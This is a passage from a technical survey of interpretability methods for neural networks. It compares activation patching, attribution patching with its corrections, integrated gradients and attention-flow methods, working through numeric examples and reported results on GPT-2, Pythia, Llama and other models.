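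The two tests can disagree. If an output requires both A and B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't recover the output because B is still missing, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone recovers the output, while corrupting A alone changes nothing because B is still intact.

A component can also be sufficient while depending on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps.

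Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one alone. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP blocks in groups of 3, 5 and 10, and found peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums of the single-layer effects. Layers that depend on one another would produce this pattern, but measuring the effects in probabilities, which don't add up as logits do, might also produce it.

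### Choosing the output measure

Measuring probability instead of logit difference can hide a harmful component. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the probability of the original right answer fell to 0.03 on average. Restoring a negative name mover, a head that works against that answer, could then lower its probability by at most 0.03. Their threshold for detection was a drop of about 0.027, and one of the two negative name movers caused a drop of only 0.022, so they missed it. Logit difference has no such floor, and they detected both heads with it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they could detect the two heads only with logit difference.

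The choice of measure also changed where factual recall seemed to happen. With swapped subjects in GPT-2 XL, the total MLP effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Under noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

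Logit difference can also make damage look like partial repair. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model, leaving it with no strong preference, still narrows the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. The log-probability of the right answer avoids this problem, but it levels off once the model is nearly certain. Accuracy changes only when a patch switches the model from one answer to another, so it can hide a real contributor or give all the credit to the last of many. KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved, counts helpful and harmful components alike but also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

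### States the network never reaches by itself

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes a model *off distribution*, into internal states that ordinary text does not produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that copying values from a normal prompt can do the same. For example, if the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, one prompt might give (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Taking the first neuron's value from the first prompt and the second neuron's from the second gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper proves that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem.

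They also measured the divergence in Llama models for three common methods:

- adding the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts
- replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations as combinations of a few features
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find directions whose values, when swapped between prompts, make the model behave as if a chosen variable had changed.

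All three produced states further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

Interventions can leave a model's internal states close to the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked this for patching, noise and steering (adding a fixed vector) in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Altered states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction, and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Those lengths look normal, since the length ratios between natural pairs of states ranged from 0.90 to 1.11. But most natural pairs had similarities of at least 0.997, so a similarity just above 0.99 would still be unusual. Better evidence against general disruption is that the interventions shifted states by similar amounts at different token positions, but affected the model's answer at only one.

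According to Grant and colleagues, whether a divergence matters depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. A change is usually harmless if it lies in the *null space* of the next weight matrix $W$, the set of vectors $v$ with $Wv = 0$, because it doesn't affect the matrix's output. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a value, an unnaturally large positive value gives the same answer as a normal positive one. Harmful, or "pernicious", divergence activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind.

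They construct an example in which a network assigns a state to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. Each unit outputs zero when its input is negative. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit receives $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$, which is not positive for any of the four. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now assigns this state to class A, as the researcher hoped, but only because the third unit, which no natural class A state activates, outputs 0.5.

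Mean ablation can also produce an unnatural value when a component's natural values fall into separate groups. For example, the average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not assign to class A because all three units are zero.

A harmful divergence may also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the patched state still gives A in some contexts but gives an unrelated class C once a context variable passes 0.75. Without the patch, no value below 1 produces C. Testing every context is not feasible, so a patch that seems safe on the tested prompts may fail on others.

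As a remedy, Grant and colleagues train DAS with an added penalty on the distance between each patched state and the average of natural states that have the intended variable values. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. Directions found this way also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Staying closer to natural states reduces the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't rule it out, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for identifying the harmful cases.

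*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, automates a rough version of the distinction. It flags patched values that lie far from a component's normal range, and labels them pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the effect of changing the whole input. However, patching a component that matters should also have a large effect, so the label is only a reason to investigate.

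### The dispute over patching a single direction

DAS and similar methods patch one direction in a component's activations and leave the rest alone. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a vector of length 1, patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v .$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

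An example with two neurons shows how this can happen. The horizontal axis is a *disconnected* neuron, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on anything later. The vertical axis is a *dormant* neuron, which can affect the output but is zero on both prompts. The activations are then (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Patching either neuron alone leaves the output unchanged, because the disconnected neuron cannot affect it and the dormant neuron has the same value on both prompts.

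We now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations have coordinates $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along this line, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to B's activation and gives (0, 1). Through this patch, a difference in the disconnected neuron sets the dormant neuron to 1, a value it takes on neither prompt, and the output changes.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons but outputs a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first in the Mary-and-John task. They searched an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and also the residual stream after the same layer. They then removed the disconnected part of the MLP direction and patched again.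 The residual stream has no strictly disconnected part, so for that direction they removed the part that has no effect on the name movers' queries before patching again.

| What they patched | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name: MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
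| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A reduction above 100% means the average preference reversed. The direction in the stream passes both checks. The direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the block's weights with random numbers.

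Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Natural activations generally vary in disconnected directions too, so a good direction may overlap with them. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues that copies its input $x$. Its hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the signal travels through $h_3$. Patching $h_3$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the original change. The test therefore seems to reject the obviously correct direction.

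That result depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. The patching formula requires length 1, so Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling makes the discrepancy larger, but the hidden values then become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. This still doesn't show that the test works in the toy network, because the suspicious direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ passes too. Only one direction there affects the output, and removing the disconnected part of almost any vector leaves that direction. The toy example cannot settle the dispute, and Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating its hidden layer makes the suspicious direction look like the natural one.

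Wu and colleagues also argue that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. They point out that halving a preference means very little if the preference was tiny to begin with. But here the normal preference is about 3.5 logits, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits, a substantial effect for one direction in one component. The low success rate shows that this direction can't control the answer by itself, but it doesn't explain why the effect depends so heavily on activity that doesn't affect the block's output.

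It is harder to tell whether the MLP block really contains two useful signals that cancel. In the two-neuron example, the diagonals $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ both differ between the prompts, and they make equal and opposite contributions to the dormant neuron. The geometry is consistent with describing the intervention either as activating a dormant pathway or as separating a cancelling pair. Makelov and colleagues accept this, but consider cancellation less likely. They argue that such a direction should exist in almost every MLP block between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those blocks took part in the task. The random-weights result supports them, since training cannot have built a cancelling mechanism into random weights.

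Makelov and colleagues therefore show that a successful patch along one direction is not enough to prove that the model normally uses that direction, while Wu and colleagues show that a direction can't be dismissed just because it overlaps with disconnected ones. Their results agree on where the name information is. In experiments with DAS, Wu and colleagues changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases when they patched the residual stream, but in only 4% when they patched the MLP activations. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because everything written at a token position has to pass through it.

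The same geometry affects attempts to edit facts. Meng and colleagues change a stored fact by making a small, targeted change to an MLP block's output weights. Makelov and colleagues found that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, an intervention on a single direction closely reproduces these edits but has almost no effect without its disconnected part. They also trained directions to swap one fact for another. Wu and colleagues rightly object that training and testing on a single pair of facts may only produce a direction that forces the second answer. But such a direction still changes the model's output, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

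## Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component on every pair of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla computes 2.7 billion neuron values on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one would take 2.7 billion runs. *Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects from two runs and one gradient calculation. Nanda proposed it in *Attribution Patching* as a fast way to find candidates for exact tests.

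Let $F(z)$ be the output measure, such as a logit difference, when a component has the value $z$ and the model recomputes everything after it. Patching changes the value to $z'$. If $F$ is roughly a straight line between the two values, its slope at $z$ is enough to estimate the effect:

$$F(z') - F(z) \;\approx\; (z' - z)\cdot \nabla F(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla F(z)$ lists how fast $F$ changes with each entry of $z$. A *forward pass* is one run of the model from input to output. A *backward pass* starts from the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer. It gives the gradient for every activation at once and takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Attribution patching needs a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, however many components there are. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each of 100 token positions takes 120,000 forward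 passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching reduces the compute by a factor of about 30,000.

The gradient includes the responses of later components, so this estimates the total effect. In the earlier example, head P adds 1.0 to a logit and head N adds −0.7 times whatever P adds. The slope of the logit with respect to P's output is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and removing P changes that output by −1, so the estimate is −0.3. The estimate is exact because the example is linear.

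On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for head outputs, for queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP block.

### Where the slope misleads

*Saturated attention.* If the score of one key changes while the others stay fixed, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve,

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

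where $s$ is the key's score relative to the others. The curve is almost flat when the weight is near 0 or 1. Suppose a head adds $4w$ to a logit, and patching the key lowers $s$ from 8 to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, and the logit falls by 3.52. But the slope of the curve at 8 is only 0.000335, so the estimate is 4 × 0.000335 × (−10) = −0.013. The key looks irrelevant.

*Curvature over a large change.* Normalisation often causes this error. Suppose the final stream is (1, 0), the model divides it by its length, and the logit is the first entry of the result. Replacing the stream with (0, 1) lowers the logit from 1 to 0, but the gradient estimate of the change is zero, because changing the vector's length doesn't affect the normalised result and a tiny sideways step barely affects its first entry. The estimate would be accurate for a small patch, because a sideways step of 0.1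 lowers the logit by only 0.005. Nanda expected the estimates to be almost perfect for patches to the stream near the last layer, since little computation remains there, but found that normalisation made them inaccurate. Holding the normalisation factor fixed in the backward pass may help. In the example, this gives exactly −1, the true change, because the two vectors have the same length.

*Cancellation.* Suppose that removing P has a direct effect of −1.0 and that N's response restores 0.8, for a total of −0.2. If N's response is curved, extrapolating from its slope at P's normal value might give 0.99 instead of 0.8. The estimated total is then −0.01, one twentieth of the true effect. An error of about 24% in N's response changes the total this much because the response largely cancels the direct effect.

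Nonlinear compensation can also make a component look more important in a gradient estimate than in exact patching. If later heads fully make up for a removed head, its total effect is zero, but the slope at its normal value may not be zero. Nanda considers this partly an advantage, since attribution patching can detect a redundant head that exact patching would miss.

### The repairs in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, addresses saturation and cancellation separately. For a query or key, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the saturation example, the weight changes by −0.880 and the logit changes by 4 per unit of weight, so the estimate is −3.52, which is correct. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

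For cancellation, AtP\* uses *GradDrop*. During a backward pass, it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which is equivalent to holding that output at its normal value. It repeats this for each of the $L$ layers and combines the resulting estimates $\hat I_\ell$ into a score:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_\ell\big| .$$

Suppose the model has ten layers, P and N are in different layers, and nothing else responds to P. Dropping N's layer gives an estimate of −1.0, dropping P's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other eight gives −0.01. P's score is (1.0 + 0.08)/9 = 0.12, which is no longer near zero. But this score is not an estimate of the total effect, which is 0.2 in size. GradDrop ranks components, and it needs $L$ extra backward passes, or about half as many if the calculation reuses intermediate results.

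Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest effects, including an exact patch to confirm each one. Attribution patching outperformed the alternatives, such as patching components in random groups, and AtP\* was even better at avoiding missed components. On a prompt about cities and countries in the largest model, GradDrop recovered three important neurons that attribution patching had ranked far too low. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if their direct and indirect effects largely cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

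Measuring the top candidates' effects exactly removes false positives, but it can't find components that the estimates ranked too low. To check for such components, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the average effect with and without a given component in the subset. This gives a statistical upper bound on the effects the search might have missed. They recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts. Over many prompts, cancellation tends to average out, so they suggest using only the query and key repair for attention, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

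### Averaging gradients along a path

A slope measured at one end can mislead, but the average slope over the whole change cannot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this fact to divide a network's output among its inputs. Their method, *integrated gradients*, moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$. The score of input entry $i$ is

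$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the rate at which $F$ changes along the line is the sum of each entry's slope times that entry's rate of change. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in $F$.

In practice, researchers average the gradient at a few points. In the saturated attention example, taking the slope at scores of 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 gives an estimate of −3.57, close to the true −3.52.

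When scores sum to the total change in output, each score generally differs from the effect of changing that part alone. If $F = x_1x_2$ and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each entry 0.5. But patching either entry back to 0 removes the whole output, so each has an exact effect of size 1. The results differ because integrated gradients splits the interaction between the two entries, while patching counts it in full for each.

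Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units. The *conductance* of a unit is the part of the inputs' scores that flows through it. If $h$ is the unit's value as the input moves along the line, its conductance is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The original calculation needed custom gradient code and scaled poorly. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proved that it equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, which standard software can handle. A layer's scores sum to the change in output if every route from input to output passes through that layer. In a transformer, this is true of the full residual stream after a layer but not of a single MLP block, because the stream also goes around the block.

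In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to hidden units of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images. They averaged over 10 points and summed the scores across each channel (a group of units that detect the same pattern in different places). A strongly active unit could have a negative score if its activity counted against the predicted class. They then looked for groups of channels whose scores rose and fell together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the groups most associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on those spiders and left other classes largely unaffected.

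The same idea works for the connections in a circuit. *Edge attribution patching* estimates the effect of changing only what one component sends to another by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposed EAP-IG, which also uses gradients at points between the two prompts' activations. On many tasks, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than circuits from a single gradient did, though circuits chosen by exact patching were sometimes better than both. Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by how well they reproduced the model's behaviour because overlap with a previously published circuit doesn't guarantee that a new one will do so.

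### Replacing the gradient with relevance rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the attribution patching formula but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older method starts from the output and divides it among the components of each earlier layer in turn. In a transformer, it amounts to a modified backward pass:

- It treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants.
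- The GELU activation function multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The modified pass treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant.
- When two values multiply each other, as in a gate, each gets half the credit. Otherwise the factors 2 and 3 would each get credit for the full product of 6, making 12 in total.

RelP's GELU rule helps where the slope is misleadingly small. At $x = -0.75$ the function's slope is 0.0008, while $\Phi(x)$, which RelP uses in place of the slope, is 0.227. Changing $x$ to 0 raises the function's value by 0.170. The gradient estimate is 0.0006, whereas RelP gives 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.170. RelP is exact here because the new $x$ is zero. Changing $x$ to 2 raises the function's value by 2.12, but RelP gives only 0.62.

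Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 Mary-and-John prompt pairs in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. RelP's estimates correlated better with the exact effects, especially for the residual stream and the MLP blocks. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. The researchers also used RelP to search for the features behind subject–verb agreement in a 70-million-parameter model. The circuits it found were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needs more compute.

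A high correlation doesn't mean that the estimates are the right size, since doubling them all would leave the correlation unchanged. The rule for attention holds attention weights constant, so the scores omit any effect that travels through queries and keys. Four heads in the Mary-and-John circuit work mainly by changing the name movers' queries, and their scores would not include that effect.

### Correcting for curvature

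Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the approximation. With $\delta = z' - z$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $F$, which describes how its slope changes, the corrected estimate is

$$\nabla F(z)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

The full matrix $H$ would be far too large to compute, but the correction requires only the product $H\delta$, which can be computed with a second backward pass through the first. In their timings, the correction took about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

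Dividing the size of the new term by the size of the original estimate gives a *reliability score*. A score near 1 means curvature could change the estimate completely. In the saturation example the score is about 5, so the estimate is clearly unreliable. The correction barely helps, though, because the curve is so flat at the starting point that its second derivative is also tiny. The estimate moves from −0.013 to −0.08, while the true effect is −3.52.

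For such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the change into $K$ smaller steps and correct each one. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. Five steps give −3.80 in the example. Small steps also prevent overshooting. If $s$ rises from 1 to 9, the logit rises by 1.08. The plain estimate is 6.29, and the one-step correction changes it to −5.34, which is further off and has the wrong sign. Five steps give 0.95.

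They tested attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters on the Mary-and-John task, factual recall, and a "greater-than" task in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
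|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

Here integrated gradients is run on each head separately, so in principle it recovers that head's exact effect. With 10 points per head and 1,024 heads, this takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, or about 25 days per task on one GPU. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours per task on the larger models. With the same number of backward passes per head, the five-step correction and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction was better on the other two.

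The correction worked well for names but left most of the error on facts, and finer steps may not remove it. On the Pythia task, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35, although more points should bring the estimate closer to the exact effect. Part of the measured error may therefore come from something other than curvature, such as limited numerical precision.

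Better estimates improved the ranking of heads. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the five-step correction raised the overlap between the five heads with the largest estimates and the true top five from 70.1% to 83.2%. On the Mary-and-John task, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The one-step correction moved it to 12th, and its reliability score of 1.32 had flagged the original estimate as suspect. The score also raises many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

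Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the response of later layers, not from nonlinearity at the patched component. This is plausible for attention heads, because Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, which comes after the softmax. But their neuron results suggest otherwise. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4.3% when they patched them after it. The exact effect is the same for both patches, so most of the difference in error must come from the activation function.

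They also report errors above 750% for a correction based on the curvature of the activation function $f$, which they give as $\tfrac12 f''(\text{input})\,\delta^2$. The chain rule requires multiplying this by the gradient of the output measure with respect to the neuron's output, so the result doesn't show that a proper local correction would fail. Their comparison with AtP\* is also weak, because their version of GradDrop drops components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues drop each layer in turn.

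### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

An exact patch gives a component's true effect and also shows how wrong its estimate was. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use those errors to correct components that they never patch. Their method, Guided-AP, works on a single prompt in three steps:

1. Sort the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch a few from each group exactly.
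2. Find the median error in this sample and add it to every unmeasured estimate.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

The median matters because a few components have very large errors. If five sampled errors are −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0 and 0.30, the median is −0.01, a sensible correction for a typical component. The mean is 0.052, which would move most estimates in the wrong direction. The sample must also be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the largest components, the result was worse than no correction in eight of nine settings.

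With a limit of 256 exact patches per MLP layer, Guided-AP estimated effects more accurately than using the same computing time only to patch the largest estimates. On names, facts and subject–verb agreement, its average error was 17% to 26% lower in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B. In Gemma, both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the gain was in measuring effects.

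Whether Guided-AP saved time depended on the task. On the name task in Gemma, it took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring total error below 1% of total effect, compared with 16.4 seconds for exact patching of the largest estimates. On subject–verb agreement, exact patching was faster, at 0.43 seconds against 1.25. On facts, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

Errors can also recur from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of some attention heads exactly on calibration prompts, then added each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. For facts, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact patches on the new prompts. Where such corrections helped, they were projected to save as much computation as calibration had used after 500 to 2,700 prompts. But on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B,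 the correction increased the error by 52%. The calibration had measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large, and their errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

Errors from earlier prompts can also help choose which heads to patch exactly, but this choice depends on the size of a head's error rather than its average. If a head's error is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, its average error is zero and no fixed correction helps, yet the head is worth patching on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore predict the size of each error separately from its sign. With 16 exact patches per prompt over 10,000 prompts, choosing heads this way reduced error on the name task by 12% in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates using the same total compute.

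## Adding up influence along paths

A gradient estimate combines all of a component's routes to the output into one number. To study individual routes, researchers represent the network as a graph. Each edge has a weight that measures how strongly one node affects another, and a rule combines these weights to calculate a node's influence on the output.

In a linear network, one component's total influence on another is exactly the sum over all paths between them of the product of the weights along each path. In the running example, head P's direct path to the logit contributes 1.0 and its path through head N contributes −0.7, for a total of 0.3. Transformers are not linear, so each method needs edge weights that can sensibly be combined. Several methods use weights that cannot be negative, so they either count N's correction as extra influence or leave it out.

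### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, built the graph from attention weights. Its nodes are the token positions at each layer. Attention in a high layer shows which positions a head draws on, but by then each position holds a mixture of many tokens. To trace the mixture back to the input, they average the attention matrix $W_{att}$ over a layer's heads and add the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection:

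$$A = 0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I .$$

The equal split is an assumption, since the attention block may add much more or much less than the stream already holds.

*Attention rollout* treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along an edge. It multiplies the matrices of successive layers, which is the same as multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products. *Attention flow* treats each weight as the capacity of an edge and computes the largest flow that the graph can carry between two nodes.

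Suppose a model has two tokens and two layers, and the first token attends only to itself. After the identity is added, the second token's weights are 0.3 on the first token and 0.7 on itself in layer 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 in layer 2. The rollout score of the first token for the second token's final state is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. Attention flow limits each path to its smallest weight, so the score is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

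For their main test, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But when they compared the scores with input gradients in a DistilBERT model trained to classify sentiment, none of the three methods correlated above 0.14.

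Attention weights are never negative, so neither method can show that a token counts against an answer. In a sentence about an "article" on large "systems", both methods gave high weight to the subject, "article", and to "systems", the plural noun that could mislead the model. Both methods also ignore what the attention heads move and what the MLP blocks do with it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the model's hidden states change.

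Rollout gives the same scores whichever output a researcher wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. It also works less well for models that generate text, because later positions can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, which biases the scores towards the first tokens unless the researcher corrects for it. *AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted version of rollout on a question-answering dataset, where it had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that manipulates attention and measures the change in output.

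### Influence patterns in BERT

Derivatives can be negative, and they cover the whole computation instead of attention alone. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, used them as edge weights. A *pattern* $\pi$ is a list of nodes that a path must pass through, in order, with any route allowed between them. Its influence is

$$\mathcal I(\pi) = \mathbb E_z \prod_i \frac{\partial \pi_i(z)}{\partial \pi_{i-1}(z)},$$

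where $z$ moves along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, as in integrated gradients. By the chain rule, this product equals the sum over all the paths that fit the pattern.

BERT has too many paths to rank one by one, so Lu and colleagues start with a pattern that contains only an input word and the output. At each layer, they add the token position that gives the pattern the most influence. They then refine each step by choosing either a single attention head or the skip connection, which bypasses the attention block.

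Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes in the refined patterns. In sentences about farmers, for example, information about whether the subject was plural stayed at the subject's position until a head in the last layer moved it. This explains part of rollout's weakness, because attention weights do not measure information that bypasses the attention block. However, 75.4% is a share of the chosen nodes, not of all influence. The search compares the skip connection with each head separately, so it can choose the skip connection even when the heads together carry more.

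As a test, Lu and colleagues kept only the nodes in the patterns for words that favoured the right answer and set the others to zero. On verbs that follow a relative clause, the patterns of token positions preserved the intact model's accuracy of 96%, while patterns based on attention weights gave 61% and the refined patterns gave 70%. Replacing each skip connection in the refined patterns with all of that layer's heads reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance.

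The reduced model did better than the intact one on reflexive pronouns such as "himself", with 99% accuracy on gender compared with 73%. The test had removed words that pushed towards the wrong answer. High accuracy therefore shows that the patterns are enough to produce right answers, but not that they reproduce the model's normal behaviour.

The search can also miss a correction even though the edge weights keep their signs. In the running example, the pattern that contains only P and the logit has an influence of 0.3. The search can next choose the direct route, with an influence of 1.0, or the route through N, with an influence of −0.7. It chooses the direct route, so the explanation omits N.

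### ALTI and information flow routes

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, used the vectors that attention moves instead of the attention weights alone. Their method is ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions). It writes an attention block's output at one position, including the residual connection and normalisation, as a sum $y$ with one vector $z_j$ for each source position. The weight of source $j$ depends on how close its vector comes to the whole sum:

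$$p_j = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j\rVert_1\big), \qquad \text{weight}_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of weights across layers, as rollout does. In tests that deleted the highest-scoring tokens to see how far the model's prediction changed, it was more faithful than gradient-based methods.

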